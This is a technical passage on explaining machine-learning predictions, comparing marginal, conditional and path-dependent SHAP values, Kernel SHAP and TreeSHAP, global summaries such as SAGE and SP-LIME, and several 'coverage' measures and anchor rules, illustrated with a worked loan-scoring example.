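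Estimating the conditional averages is also difficult. The obvious method averages the predictions for all patients who match the case on the known features. With precise measurements, often only the patient in question matches. Any single measurement then identifies the patient and determines the prediction, so the first feature added is credited with the entire gap between the average prediction and the patient's. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same value, whatever the model does. The paper notes that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would produce this result. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones avoids it, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients must be.

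### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal choice suits questions about a particular model, while the conditional choice suits questions about the world that its training data came from.

Their example of the first is a loan refusal. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then reset up to ten features to their averages in each order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one. However, a logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, and in a linear model, resetting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly the feature's marginal SHAP value. The marginal ranking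 was therefore almost bound to do better, which makes the result weaker evidence than it looks, and it may not carry over to models with interactions.

In the second example, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their average conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. Crediting unused features helped here because the model may have dropped a causal gene and kept a correlated one. The loan data has the same ambiguity. Since missed payments and short histories always occur together, a training procedure could have used either, and a model with C in place of A would give every applicant the same score as the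 original model. Conditional SHAP gives identical explanations for the two models.

Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and explained it with marginal SHAP. Because the weights were spread out, the SHAP values divided the credit among the correlated genes. For scientific discovery, choosing a suitable model may therefore be an alternative to choosing the conditional value function.

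What an auditor can learn from this behaviour also depends on what they know about the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other features received less. They suggest using this to find out whether a model relies on a sensitive characteristic through its correlates. That could work, but only if the auditor already knows that the characteristic is not an input, because the list of SHAP values alone does not distinguish direct use from correlation. They mention that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies, and it would be simpler to interpret.

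Marginal SHAP has its own drawback, because it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the loan example, it creates applicants who have missed a payment but have a long credit history. This does no harm in the original model, which ignores C. But suppose the lender's formula had an extra term, $100A(1-C)$. For every real applicant, A equals C and the term is zero, so no score or decision changes. The marginal SHAP values still change, to 46.25 for the missed payment, 16.25 for the debt and −25 for the short history. An applicant who read them would think that the short history had helped. The conditional SHAP values stay at 10, 17.5 and 10.

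It is hard to call the −25 wrong, because the new formula does use C, and being "true to the model" includes reflecting how the model behaves on people who could not exist. Complicated models are not trained on such inputs, so they may do almost anything there. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both choices, because the marginal one takes the model outside its data and the conditional one requires a second model of how the features are related.

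The marginal choice seems better for explaining a refusal, because an input that the lender's model does not use should not appear among the reasons. A lender with strongly correlated inputs can also treat them as one feature. If the missed payment and the short history enter and leave together, the pair gets 21.25 and the debt gets 16.25 under both value functions, and the extra term makes no difference. This works because the pair is independent of the debt. However, the explanation then no longer distinguishes the missed payment from the short history. The SHAP library can group columns by correlation, but it does not reduce each group to a single number.

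### Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^M$ sets of features, and each value is an average over the reference data. That means eight values for three features and about a million for 20. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Sampling feature orders at random and averaging the amounts that each feature adds gives unbiased estimates, but it can take many model runs.

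Kernel SHAP gets the values from a regression instead. It uses the same kind of on/off rows as LIME and fits the same kind of linear formula, but with no complexity penalty and with a different weight for each row:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that are on. The weight is infinite for the row with everything on and for the row with everything off, so the fitted formula must match the model's output in both. Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted least-squares fit over all the rows then gives exactly the Shapley values.

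For the loan model and a clean-record reference, the formula must return 10 with every feature off and 70 with every feature on. With three features, the other six rows each have a weight of 1/3. The best fit has coefficients of 35, 25 and 0. It predicts 45 for an applicant with only a missed payment, whose real score is 30, and 35 for one with only high debt, whose real score is 20. Local accuracy therefore guarantees the formula's output only at the two end points, and its predictions for the other rows can be far from the real scores.

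LIME's kernel gives the most weight to copies that closely resemble the applicant. The Shapley kernel is symmetric. With ten features, a copy that keeps one of the applicant's values has the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and each has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. So although SHAP explains a single prediction, it does not describe the model's behaviour close to that input in the way LIME tries to.

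In the loan example, LIME with equal weights gave the same values as SHAP, 35 and 25, but the two methods give different values when three features act together. For the detector whose shape falls across three patches of an image, LIME gave each patch about 1/4. SHAP gives each patch 1/3 when the reference is an image with every patch hidden, so the values add up to the whole output. If the shape falls across six patches, SHAP gives each patch 1/6 and LIME gives each about 1/32.

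Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP, sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its inputs and one that used only three of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling to estimate a SHAP value accurately. LIME's values sometimes differed clearly from those of the other two methods, which is expected because LIME estimates a different quantity. The experiment is therefore evidence about speed and does not show that LIME's answers are wrong.

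According to its documentation, the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP by default evaluates $2M + 2048$ on/off rows per prediction, where $M$ is the number of features. That covers every possible row for up to 11 features. With 30 features there are about a billion rows, and the default covers 2,108 of them. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the function also keeps only the ten strongest features by default. With 30 features, at least 20 therefore get exactly zero, and the values of the other ten must still add up to the full gap. A zero may mean that the model ignores the feature or only that the feature was not among the ten strongest. Anyone who wants to rely on the guarantee for unused features should turn this selection off.

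The Independent masker, the library's standard method for filling blanks in tables, also limits the reference data to 100 rows by default. If 10% of past applicants have missed a payment, one sample of 100 might contain seven of them and another might contain 13. If 40% of applicants have high debt, independently of missed payments, the refused applicant's value for the missed payment would be about 38 with the first sample and 36 with the second. Differences of this size rarely matter, but they can when two features are nearly tied or when the important cases are rare. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released in May, added a log message for when the library cuts the reference data.

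For large datasets, the documentation suggests using a single reference row or a summary made by clustering. A cluster centre can have values that no real applicant could have, such as 0.1 missed payments. The loan formula works with that value, but a decision tree would send it down one side of a split.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a much faster exact method for decision trees and ensembles of trees. In a tree, each case passes through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the score. Many sets of known features lead to the same leaves, so TreeSHAP follows these sets down the tree together and counts them by size, because the Shapley weights depend only on size. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this cuts the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. With $M = 100$ features and trees of depth $D = 10$, the factor $2^{100}$ becomes 100. *Consistent Individualized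 Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* reports explaining a prediction of 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

That figure is for the path-dependent mode, which needs no separate reference data. At each split, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch if the feature is known; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. The paper presents this as an estimate of the conditional average, but the result depends on the order of the splits.

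Suppose the loan data changes so that 40% of applicants have both a missed payment and the debt, 40% have neither, 10% have only the missed payment, and 10% have only the debt. The average score is now 37. Two programmers each write the loan model as a tree, one splitting first on the missed payment and the other on the debt. The two trees give each applicant the same score.

| Value function | Missed payment | High debt |
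|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 19 | 14 |
| Conditional | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Path-dependent, payment split first | 25 | 8 |
| Path-dependent, debt split first | 11.5 | 21.5 |

Each row adds up to the same 33 points, but the top feature in path-dependent mode depends on how the programmer arranged the tree. Suppose only the debt is known. Among applicants with high debt, 80% have missed a payment. In the tree that splits on payments first, both branches of that split get a weight of one half because the debt has not been used yet. In the other tree, the debt is used first, so the missed-payment branch gets the correct weight of 80%. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reports a consistent explanation in an email from Lundberg, according to which the method assumes that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". The discrepancies probably cancel to some extent in an ensemble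 of hundreds of trees with different split orders, but this is not guaranteed.

TreeSHAP's other mode, interventional, uses the marginal value function with a reference dataset that the user supplies, so rearranging a tree without changing its predictions does not change the SHAP values. The running time grows in proportion to the number of reference rows, and the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows.

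The tree explainer in the current SHAP library defaults to "auto", which runs the interventional mode if the user passes reference data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Leaving out this optional argument changes what the values measure, but the output looks the same. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python library, defaults to the path-dependent mode. A file that records only "TreeSHAP" omits the mode, which readers need to know to interpret the values.

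A report of SHAP values should also state their units. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular package for tree ensembles, the SHAP library explains the log-odds by default. A SHAP value of 0.8 is then a contribution of 0.8 to the log-odds, not 80 percentage points, and the total must be converted to give a probability. The library can explain probabilities directly, but only in interventional mode. Attributions for log-odds and for probabilities are separate, because a model that is additive in log-odds generally has interactions when its output is a probability.

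A faster setting, "approximate", uses the Saabas method from the fever example. According to the documentation, this method lacks the consistency guarantee and gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

### Linear models and neural networks

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_jx_j$, marginal SHAP needs no sampling:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]), \qquad \phi_0 = b + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j].$$

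The starting value $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives $\phi_0 = b$ for this result, which is correct only if the weighted feature averages sum to zero. Suppose half of all applicants have each mark in the additive lender's score, 10 + 35A + 25B. The SHAP values for an applicant with both marks are 17.5 and 12.5. The average score is 40, and 40 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 70, the applicant's score, as local accuracy requires. Starting from $b = 10$ would give only 40. A figure in the same paper correctly describes the starting value as the average prediction.

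Conditional SHAP is harder to compute, even for linear models. Chen and colleagues derived a method for features with a joint normal distribution. It does the exponential-time computation once, and each new case then takes a few matrix multiplications. They also simulated the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ for a case where every input is 1 and every feature's average is 0. With independent features, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, and the last two approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. Stronger correlation also made the sampled estimates converge more slowly.

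Neural networks have no general shortcut like TreeSHAP. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, computes values for small components of a network and passes them backwards through the layers. It is fast, but for most architectures its results are approximate, with no general guarantee of accuracy.

Some networks almost certainly have no efficient method for computing exact SHAP values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that marginal SHAP is NP-hard for a type of recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and then answers yes or no. By local accuracy, the SHAP values for one sequence add up to the network's answer minus the share of all sequences that get a yes. A fast way to compute these values would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any sequence gets a yes, which the paper shows is NP-hard. The result holds even if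 the features are independent, so the difficulty comes from the network, not from correlated data. It concerns the worst case, and a good approximation may still be possible for a particular network.

### Long texts

If every word is a feature, a 1,000-word letter given to a language model has $2^{1000}$ possible combinations of words. Kernel SHAP's default would try 4,048 of them and then keep ten words in the explanation. It is also unclear what should replace an absent word, since no reference letter has a natural substitute for each one.

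The usual way to reduce the number of combinations is to group the words. The SHAP library can arrange features in a hierarchy and divide the score among large groups first, then among the members of each group. The results are called Owen values. Ten paragraphs have only 1,024 combinations, which is practical if each run of the model takes reasonably little compute. Version 0.48.0 of the library, from June 2025, added an explainer for groups of features and support for Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups nested at several levels.

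Grouping changes the Shapley values as well as the amount of computation. Suppose a classifier flags a letter only if three particular words all appear, two in one paragraph and the third in another. Without grouping, each word gets a Shapley value of 1/3. With paragraphs as groups, each paragraph gets 1/2, so the two words that share a paragraph get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. Moving a paragraph break could therefore change which word appears most important, even if the classifier ignores paragraph breaks.

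## Summarising many explanations into a picture of the model

A lender with 50,000 explanations can't read them all, and one applicant's explanation reveals little about how the model treats the others. Analysts usually average SHAP values over many cases or plot them together. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SP-LIME, that picks a few explanations for a person to read.

### Averaging SHAP values

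The plain average of a feature's SHAP values is nearly useless. If a feature adds 30 points for half of the cases and subtracts 30 for the rest, its average SHAP value is 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. Positive and negative values normally cancel like this because SHAP measures how far each case departs from the average. If the features are independent and the explained cases also serve as the reference data, every feature's average SHAP value is zero, apart from sampling noise.

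The usual summary is therefore the mean absolute SHAP value, which drops the signs before averaging over the $n$ cases:

$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|.$$

For the feature above it is 30. For the loan model, we can compute marginal SHAP values for each of the four equally common kinds of applicant described earlier, among whom everyone with a missed payment also has a short history.

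| Applicant (A, B, C) | Score | Missed payment | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 70 | 21.25 | 16.25 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 30 | 13.75 | −16.25 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 20 | −21.25 | 8.75 | 0 |
| (0,0,0) | 10 | −13.75 | −8.75 | 0 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The additive lender's score is 10 + 35A + 25B. For every applicant, the missed payment gets 17.5 or −17.5 and the debt gets 12.5 or −12.5, so the mean absolute values are 17.5 and 12.5, the same as for the original lender. The two lenders therefore have identical bar charts, although clearing the debt would get the refused applicant a loan from the original lender but not from the additive one.

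The mean absolute SHAP value also combines the size of an effect with how common it is. Suppose an additive model adds 30 points for a recent bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have, and 1.2 points for renting a home, which half of them do. The bankruptcy feature's SHAP value is 29.7 for applicants who have one and −0.3 for everyone else, which gives a mean absolute value of 0.594. Renting has a mean of 0.6, so it ranks higher.

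### Beeswarm and dependence plots

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* introduced two plots that show every case. The summary plot, or beeswarm, has one row per feature, sorted by total absolute SHAP value. Each person has one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the person's SHAP value for that feature, its colour shows the feature's value from low to high, and dots that would overlap pile up. In the bankruptcy row, a few dots would lie far to the right of a dense clump. The two lenders' plots also differ, because the row for the missed payment has four clusters of dots for the original lender and only two for the additive one.

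The paper's example is a model of mortality risk, trained on a US health survey of 9,932 people with up to 20 years of follow-up. Age ranks highest, with a smooth change of colour from young to old. Blood pressure has a large SHAP value only for a minority with high readings. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) made the same kind of plot from a larger version of the survey, with 14,407 people and 79 features. Many medical measurements had long tails to the right and none to the left. Lundberg and colleagues take this to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long. That reasonably describes the model's predictions, but the plot can't show what would happen to a patient whose measurements changed.

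A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the mortality model, people with a blood pressure of 180 have a range of SHAP values for that feature, and colouring the dots by age shows that high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more for younger people. Vertical spread like this is a sign that features interact. At the original lender, applicants with a missed payment would have SHAP values of 21.25 or 13.75 for that feature, depending on their debt, while at the additive lender they would all have 17.5.

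The spread is reliable evidence of an interaction only if the SHAP values are marginal. For the additive model $x_1 + x_2$, with normally distributed inputs that have mean 0, equal variance and nonzero correlation $\rho$, the conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$. People with the same $x_1$ but different $x_2$ therefore get different values, even though the model has no interaction.

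SHAP interaction values separate pairwise effects from the rest and can show patterns that ordinary SHAP values hide. In the mortality model, being male always raises the predicted risk, so the beeswarm plot mainly shows a gap between the sexes. Lundberg and colleagues plotted the interaction of sex with age and found that the gap was widest at about age 60.

A beeswarm doesn't connect a person's dots across rows, so a reader can't see that the applicants with the highest values for the missed payment also have the highest values for debt. Clustering people by all their SHAP values keeps each person's values together. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* did this for 2,000 people in census data and found groups whose predicted incomes had similar explanations. All SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, so researchers don't need to decide how many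 years of schooling should count as much as ten years of age.

### Dropping features with small averages

Researchers often use the bar chart to decide which features they can discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be unsafe even when a feature's average is exactly zero. In the paper's counterexample, the data for two features lie on a ring, and the model's output on the ring clearly varies with the first feature. Marginal SHAP also uses the model's outputs at points off the ring, and the counterexample sets those outputs so that the first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. A trained model is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation by accident, but someone who wanted to hide a model's use of a feature could try to produce one.

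Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, compute the SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and average those values. A small average now guarantees that discarding the feature changes the predictions little. They prove this directly for the output of Kernel SHAP, so it holds even when that output approximates the exact values poorly. A large average is harder to interpret. If the lender's formula includes the extra term $100A(1-C)$, which is zero for every real applicant, C gets a substantial value in the shuffled data, although the lender could delete C without changing any real applicant's score.

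### Importance to accuracy

A feature can matter a great deal to a model's output and do nothing for its accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) to measure the contribution to accuracy. It applies the Shapley formula to a different value function,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\bar f, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr],$$

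where $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error), $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $f_S$ is the model's prediction when it knows only the features in $S$. The SAGE values add up to the total reduction in error that the model achieves over always predicting the average.

The earlier example had a feature that adds 30 points for half of the cases and subtracts 30 for the rest. If this feature is independent of the other features, its mean absolute SHAP value is 30 whether or not it is related to the true risk, but its SAGE value depends on that relationship. If the true risk moves by the same 30 points, using the feature lowers the mean squared error by 900, so its SAGE value is 900. If the feature is unrelated to the true risk, using it raises the error by 900, so its SAGE value is −900.

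SAGE needs true outcomes, and a lender learns only whether approved applicants repay. The loan model rejects every applicant with both a missed payment and high debt, so the lender's records contain no outcomes for them. SAGE values computed from those records would not test the 30-point interaction.

Covert and colleagues define $f_S$ with the conditional average, so features the model doesn't use can receive importance, as they do with conditional SHAP. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that this gives most features some importance and makes the list of "important" ones too long to be useful. In practice, the SAGE algorithm replaces missing features with values drawn from the marginal distribution, which brings the results closer to what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey warn against using any global Shapley score as a rule for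 selecting features. Two duplicate columns share their credit, so both can rank below a weaker feature even though removing the pair would harm the model more.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on several thousand subsets of the features in each of five datasets and checking how closely a subset's total importance correlated with the retrained model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to the best on the other two. Its lead over permutation tests, which shuffle one column at a time and measure how much the model's performance drops, was small. The correlations were 0.994 against 0.992 on bank-marketing data, and 0.861 against 0.858 on breast-cancer data. The comparison left out mean absolute SHAP, so it is not evidence that SAGE would do better than the usual bar chart of those values.

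The case for SAGE seems stronger when something has gone wrong with a model. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a copy of the bank data, the month's SAGE value dropped sharply. SAGE values are averages of SHAP values computed for the loss on each case. Lundberg and colleagues tracked these SHAP values over time for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but the values for one of the rooms changed visibly when it began. Plots of the values also revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

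### How SP-LIME chooses explanations

SP-LIME (submodular pick) starts from the number of explanations $B$ that a person is willing to read. It runs LIME on all the cases and puts the absolute weights in a matrix $W$, with one row per case and one column per feature. Each feature's importance is the square root of its column sum:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}.$$

The feature coverage of a set $V$ of cases is the total importance of the features that have a non-zero weight in at least one of them:

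$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j.$$

Suppose LIME has explained three documents that contain three words between them.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Coverage on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Document 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Column sum | 16 | 9 | 1 | |
| Importance | 4 | 3 | 1 | |

The algorithm is greedy, so it always adds the document that raises coverage most. It first picks document 2, for a coverage of 7. Document 1 would then add nothing, because word 1 is already covered, and document 3 would add 1. The algorithm picks document 3 and reaches 8, the maximum. Documents 1 and 3 together would also reach 8, so the best pair isn't unique.

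Finding the best set of $B$ documents is NP-hard in general, but greedy selection always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. At each step, adding all $B$ documents of the best set would close the remaining gap to the best coverage, so one of them must close at least $1/B$ of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $B$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/B)^B$ of the best coverage, which is less than $1/e$. The guarantee covers only the coverage computed from $W$, so it would hold even if LIME's weights misdescribed the model.

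The square root favours documents that cover a greater variety of words. A document with one word whose column sum is 16 has a coverage of 4, while a document with two words whose sums are 9 and 4 has a coverage of 5. Without the root, the figures would be 16 and 13, and the first document would be chosen instead. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, gives the formula without the root, so anyone who reports feature coverage should state which version they used.

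Madsen and colleagues consider it a major difficulty that every case must be explained first. Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees. At that rate, 50,000 decisions would take about 40 hours. Computers are faster now, and a lender could also run SP-LIME on a random sample. Images are harder to summarise because a patch in one picture has no counterpart in the next, so there are no shared columns to add up.

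### The 2016 experiments

In one of three experiments comparing SP-LIME with a random choice of cases, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated the users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests until the two had nearly the same validation accuracy but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the chosen explanations and preferred the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the better forest more often than random choice did, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial feature it saw,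 which a real person cannot be expected to do.

In another experiment, crowd workers compared the classifier of Christian and atheist newsgroup posts, which relied on words such as "Posting", with one trained on posts without many of the headers and names that revealed the answer. The original classifier was more accurate on newsgroup data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw explanations of six documents, with six words in each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. According to Madsen and colleagues, 89% chose correctly with documents selected by SP-LIME, and 75% did so even with randomly chosen documents. With 100 workers in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

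The third experiment asked workers to improve the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Ten workers each saw ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker. Five new workers then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50, and another such round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose whether the documents were chosen at random or by SP-LIME, but it rose more with SP-LIME. Workers deleted about 200 words on average with SP-LIME and 157 with random choice, so part of SP-LIME's advantage may have come from showing people a larger number of different words.

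These decade-old experiments tested whether a varied selection helps people notice bad features. The bad words in the newsgroup data were obviously unrelated to religion, but a wrong interaction between two sensible features, such as debt and missed payments, would be much harder to spot in a list of words or weights. None of the three experiments measured whether the chosen explanations together describe the whole model accurately.

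### Choosing explanations that predict the model

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) presents a more recent method, which selects explanations by how well they reproduce the model's outputs. It treats each local explanation as a small formula that can also predict the model's output for other cases. It then looks for a few formulas such that, for most cases, at least one predicts the model's output to within a set error. The paper calls the share of such cases "coverage", which is different from feature coverage.

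With a very narrow kernel, LIME's surrogate for the refused applicant is −20 + 50A + 40B, which is wrong only for the clean record. Its surrogate for the clean record is 10 + 20A + 10B, which is wrong only for the refused applicant. Together the two formulas cover everyone, but adding the second would not raise SP-LIME's coverage score, because the first already uses both features.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tried the method on twelve datasets and found that five formulas often matched the model about as well as 500 did. On a census dataset, their selection matched the model at least as closely as SP-LIME's. But on new cases from that dataset, a single linear formula fitted to all the data had a lower average error than even the full set of local explanations. A new case has no explanation of its own, so the method uses the formula assigned to the most similar training case, and this matching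 may account for some of the error. Before describing a model with a handful of local explanations, it is worth checking whether one global formula matches it more closely.

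## Measuring coverage

At least seven quantities are called coverage, or something similar, in work on SHAP and LIME. Each is a share of something, such as decisions, features or points of the score. We can quickly check what a measure establishes by computing it for an explainer we know is wrong. Suppose a lender's software ignores how the loan model works and always attributes the whole difference between an applicant's score and the score for a clean record to the short credit history. For the refused applicant, it assigns all 60 points to the short history and none to the missed payment or the debt. The model doesn't use the short history, so a measure that comes out at 100% for this "short-history explainer" can't be evidence that an explanation is right.

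### Decisions with an explanation

Delivery coverage is the simplest of the seven:

$$\text{delivery coverage} = \frac{\text{decisions with an explanation}}{\text{all decisions in the period}}.$$

Cavallo, a developer of credit-risk models, sets a target of 100% explanation coverage for models that make consequential decisions about individuals in *AI Governance Metrics Playbook*, a guide for risk managers. The measure counts every decision for which the organisation could generate an explanation on demand. A lender that stores its inputs and has the SHAP library installed could therefore score close to 100% without having explained a decision to anyone.

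Delivery coverage can differ greatly depending on which decisions are in the denominator. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are denials, and 200 decisions have no explanation. Delivery coverage is 98% overall, but if all 200 are denials, it is 100% for approved applicants and only 80% for denied ones. This could easily happen, for example, if the software fails on applications with missing entries and the model tends to deny those. The 80% is the relevant figure for compliance because US law requires lenders to send an adverse action notice, a statement of the principal reasons, when they deny credit.

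The short-history explainer would also score 98%, and so would a random number generator. Cavallo's other three explainability metrics would not detect either one. They measure whether each model has up-to-date documentation, whether the organisation can assemble an audit file within a day, and whether at least 85% of recipients find their explanations understandable. Recipients could easily understand a letter that cited a short credit history, even if the model had relied on something else.

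Some coverage targets are given without a denominator. Hull, in *How to Measure AI Impact Across Lifecycle Governance*, a blog post from a company that sells software for tracking AI-written code, recommends "SHAP values coverage" above 80% but gives no formula. This could mean 80% of decisions, features, or models.

Delivery coverage is still worth measuring because a low value is conclusive evidence of a problem. If 200 refused applicants have no explanation, the lender knows which files to check.

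### Inputs with a valid result

Software can also return a plainly useless list, such as a zero for every feature, which valid-output coverage does not count. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Its scheme lists coverage and fidelity as two of seven separate qualities. The accompanying website, from the German research centre DFKI, defines coverage as the fraction of inputs for which a method provides a valid result, with "valid" deliberately left open. A LIME explanation can count as valid if enough of the altered copies fall into the relevant class, a set of rules if at least one rule applies, and an explanation by example if a similar enough example exists. Two methods with 90% coverage may therefore have met different conditions.

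LIME needs some altered copies of an input to get the opposite label, a condition described in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). One of the systems in that paper is a neural network that labels Android apps as malicious or benign, using features such as the permissions they request. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, while many make it look benign. Switching features off therefore often changes the label of a malicious app but rarely that of a benign one. If every altered copy gets the same label, the regression fitted to those copies can't identify which features matter, and for one benign app SHAP returned only zeros. The researchers found that 5% of copies with the opposite label could be enough in some cases. Only 31% of the benign apps reached that level, and more than 65% of the whole dataset fell short. The paper recommends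 using such methods in security only where something else can make up for the missing explanations.

A list of zeros can be correct. If removing features from a benign app hardly changes the model's output, values near zero describe this accurately. The problem is the comparison, because an app stripped of its features also looks benign. The loan model has the same problem on a smaller scale. When the reference is a clean record, exact SHAP correctly gives an applicant with a clean record three zeros, because there is no difference in output to divide among the features.

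The opposite error is more serious. The short-history explainer gives every refused applicant a clear, non-zero answer, so a test for empty results would pass it every time. The security paper gives a less contrived example. It counts methods that read a network's weights directly as complete by definition, because they can always return a result. One of these methods ranks features by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. On a second malware detector, removing the features it ranked highest had little effect on the classification.

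### Cases to which a rule applies

LIME's inventors also proposed a kind of explanation that states where it applies. An anchor, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define it in *Anchors*, is an if-then rule that all but guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. For a rule $R$ that explains the prediction $f(x)$, coverage and precision are

$$\text{cov}(R) = P_{z \sim D}\bigl[R \text{ applies to } z\bigr], \qquad \text{prec}(R) = P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid R)}\bigl[f(z) = f(x)\bigr].$$

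Here $z$ is a random case from a chosen distribution $D$, and $D(\cdot \mid R)$ is $D$ restricted to cases that meet the rule's conditions. Coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies, and precision is the share of those cases for which the model makes the same decision. If each of the loan model's three inputs is an independent fair coin, the rules for a refusal compare as follows.

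| The model denies applicants with ... | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| (no conditions) | 100% | 25% |
| a short history | 50% | 25% |
| a missed payment | 50% | 50% |
| a missed payment and high debt | 25% | 100% |
| a missed payment, high debt and a short history | 12.5% | 100% |

The search for an anchor starts from the rule with no conditions and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on random cases that meet its conditions, and spends most of its samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart. At each step it keeps the ten best candidates. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the required precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. For the refused applicant, that rule is "a missed payment and high debt".

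This is the first test that the short-history explainer fails. Its rule covers as many people as "a missed payment" does, but its precision of 25% is no better than that of a rule with no conditions. The failure shows up in precision but not in coverage alone, because computing precision requires running the model.

The refused applicant gets the same SHAP values from the original lender and the additive one, whose score is 10 + 35A + 25B, but anchors also distinguish these two lenders. At the additive lender, a missed payment alone gives a score of 45, which is enough for a refusal. The anchor for the refusal is therefore "a missed payment", with 50% coverage and 100% precision, and the applicant can tell from it that clearing the debt won't help.

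Precision is an average over whatever cases $D$ contains, so it can hide an important exception. Suppose 96% of the original lender's applicants have high debt, whether or not they have missed a payment. The rule "a missed payment" then has 96% precision and qualifies as an anchor. The search selects it over the rule with both conditions because it covers slightly more applicants. The refused applicant would reasonably conclude that their debt doesn't matter, although clearing it would be enough to get the loan.

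Anchors can also be too narrow to be very useful. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts a 57% chance that a man earns more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his details would change the prediction, so the anchor needs nine conditions, and hardly anyone else meets them all.

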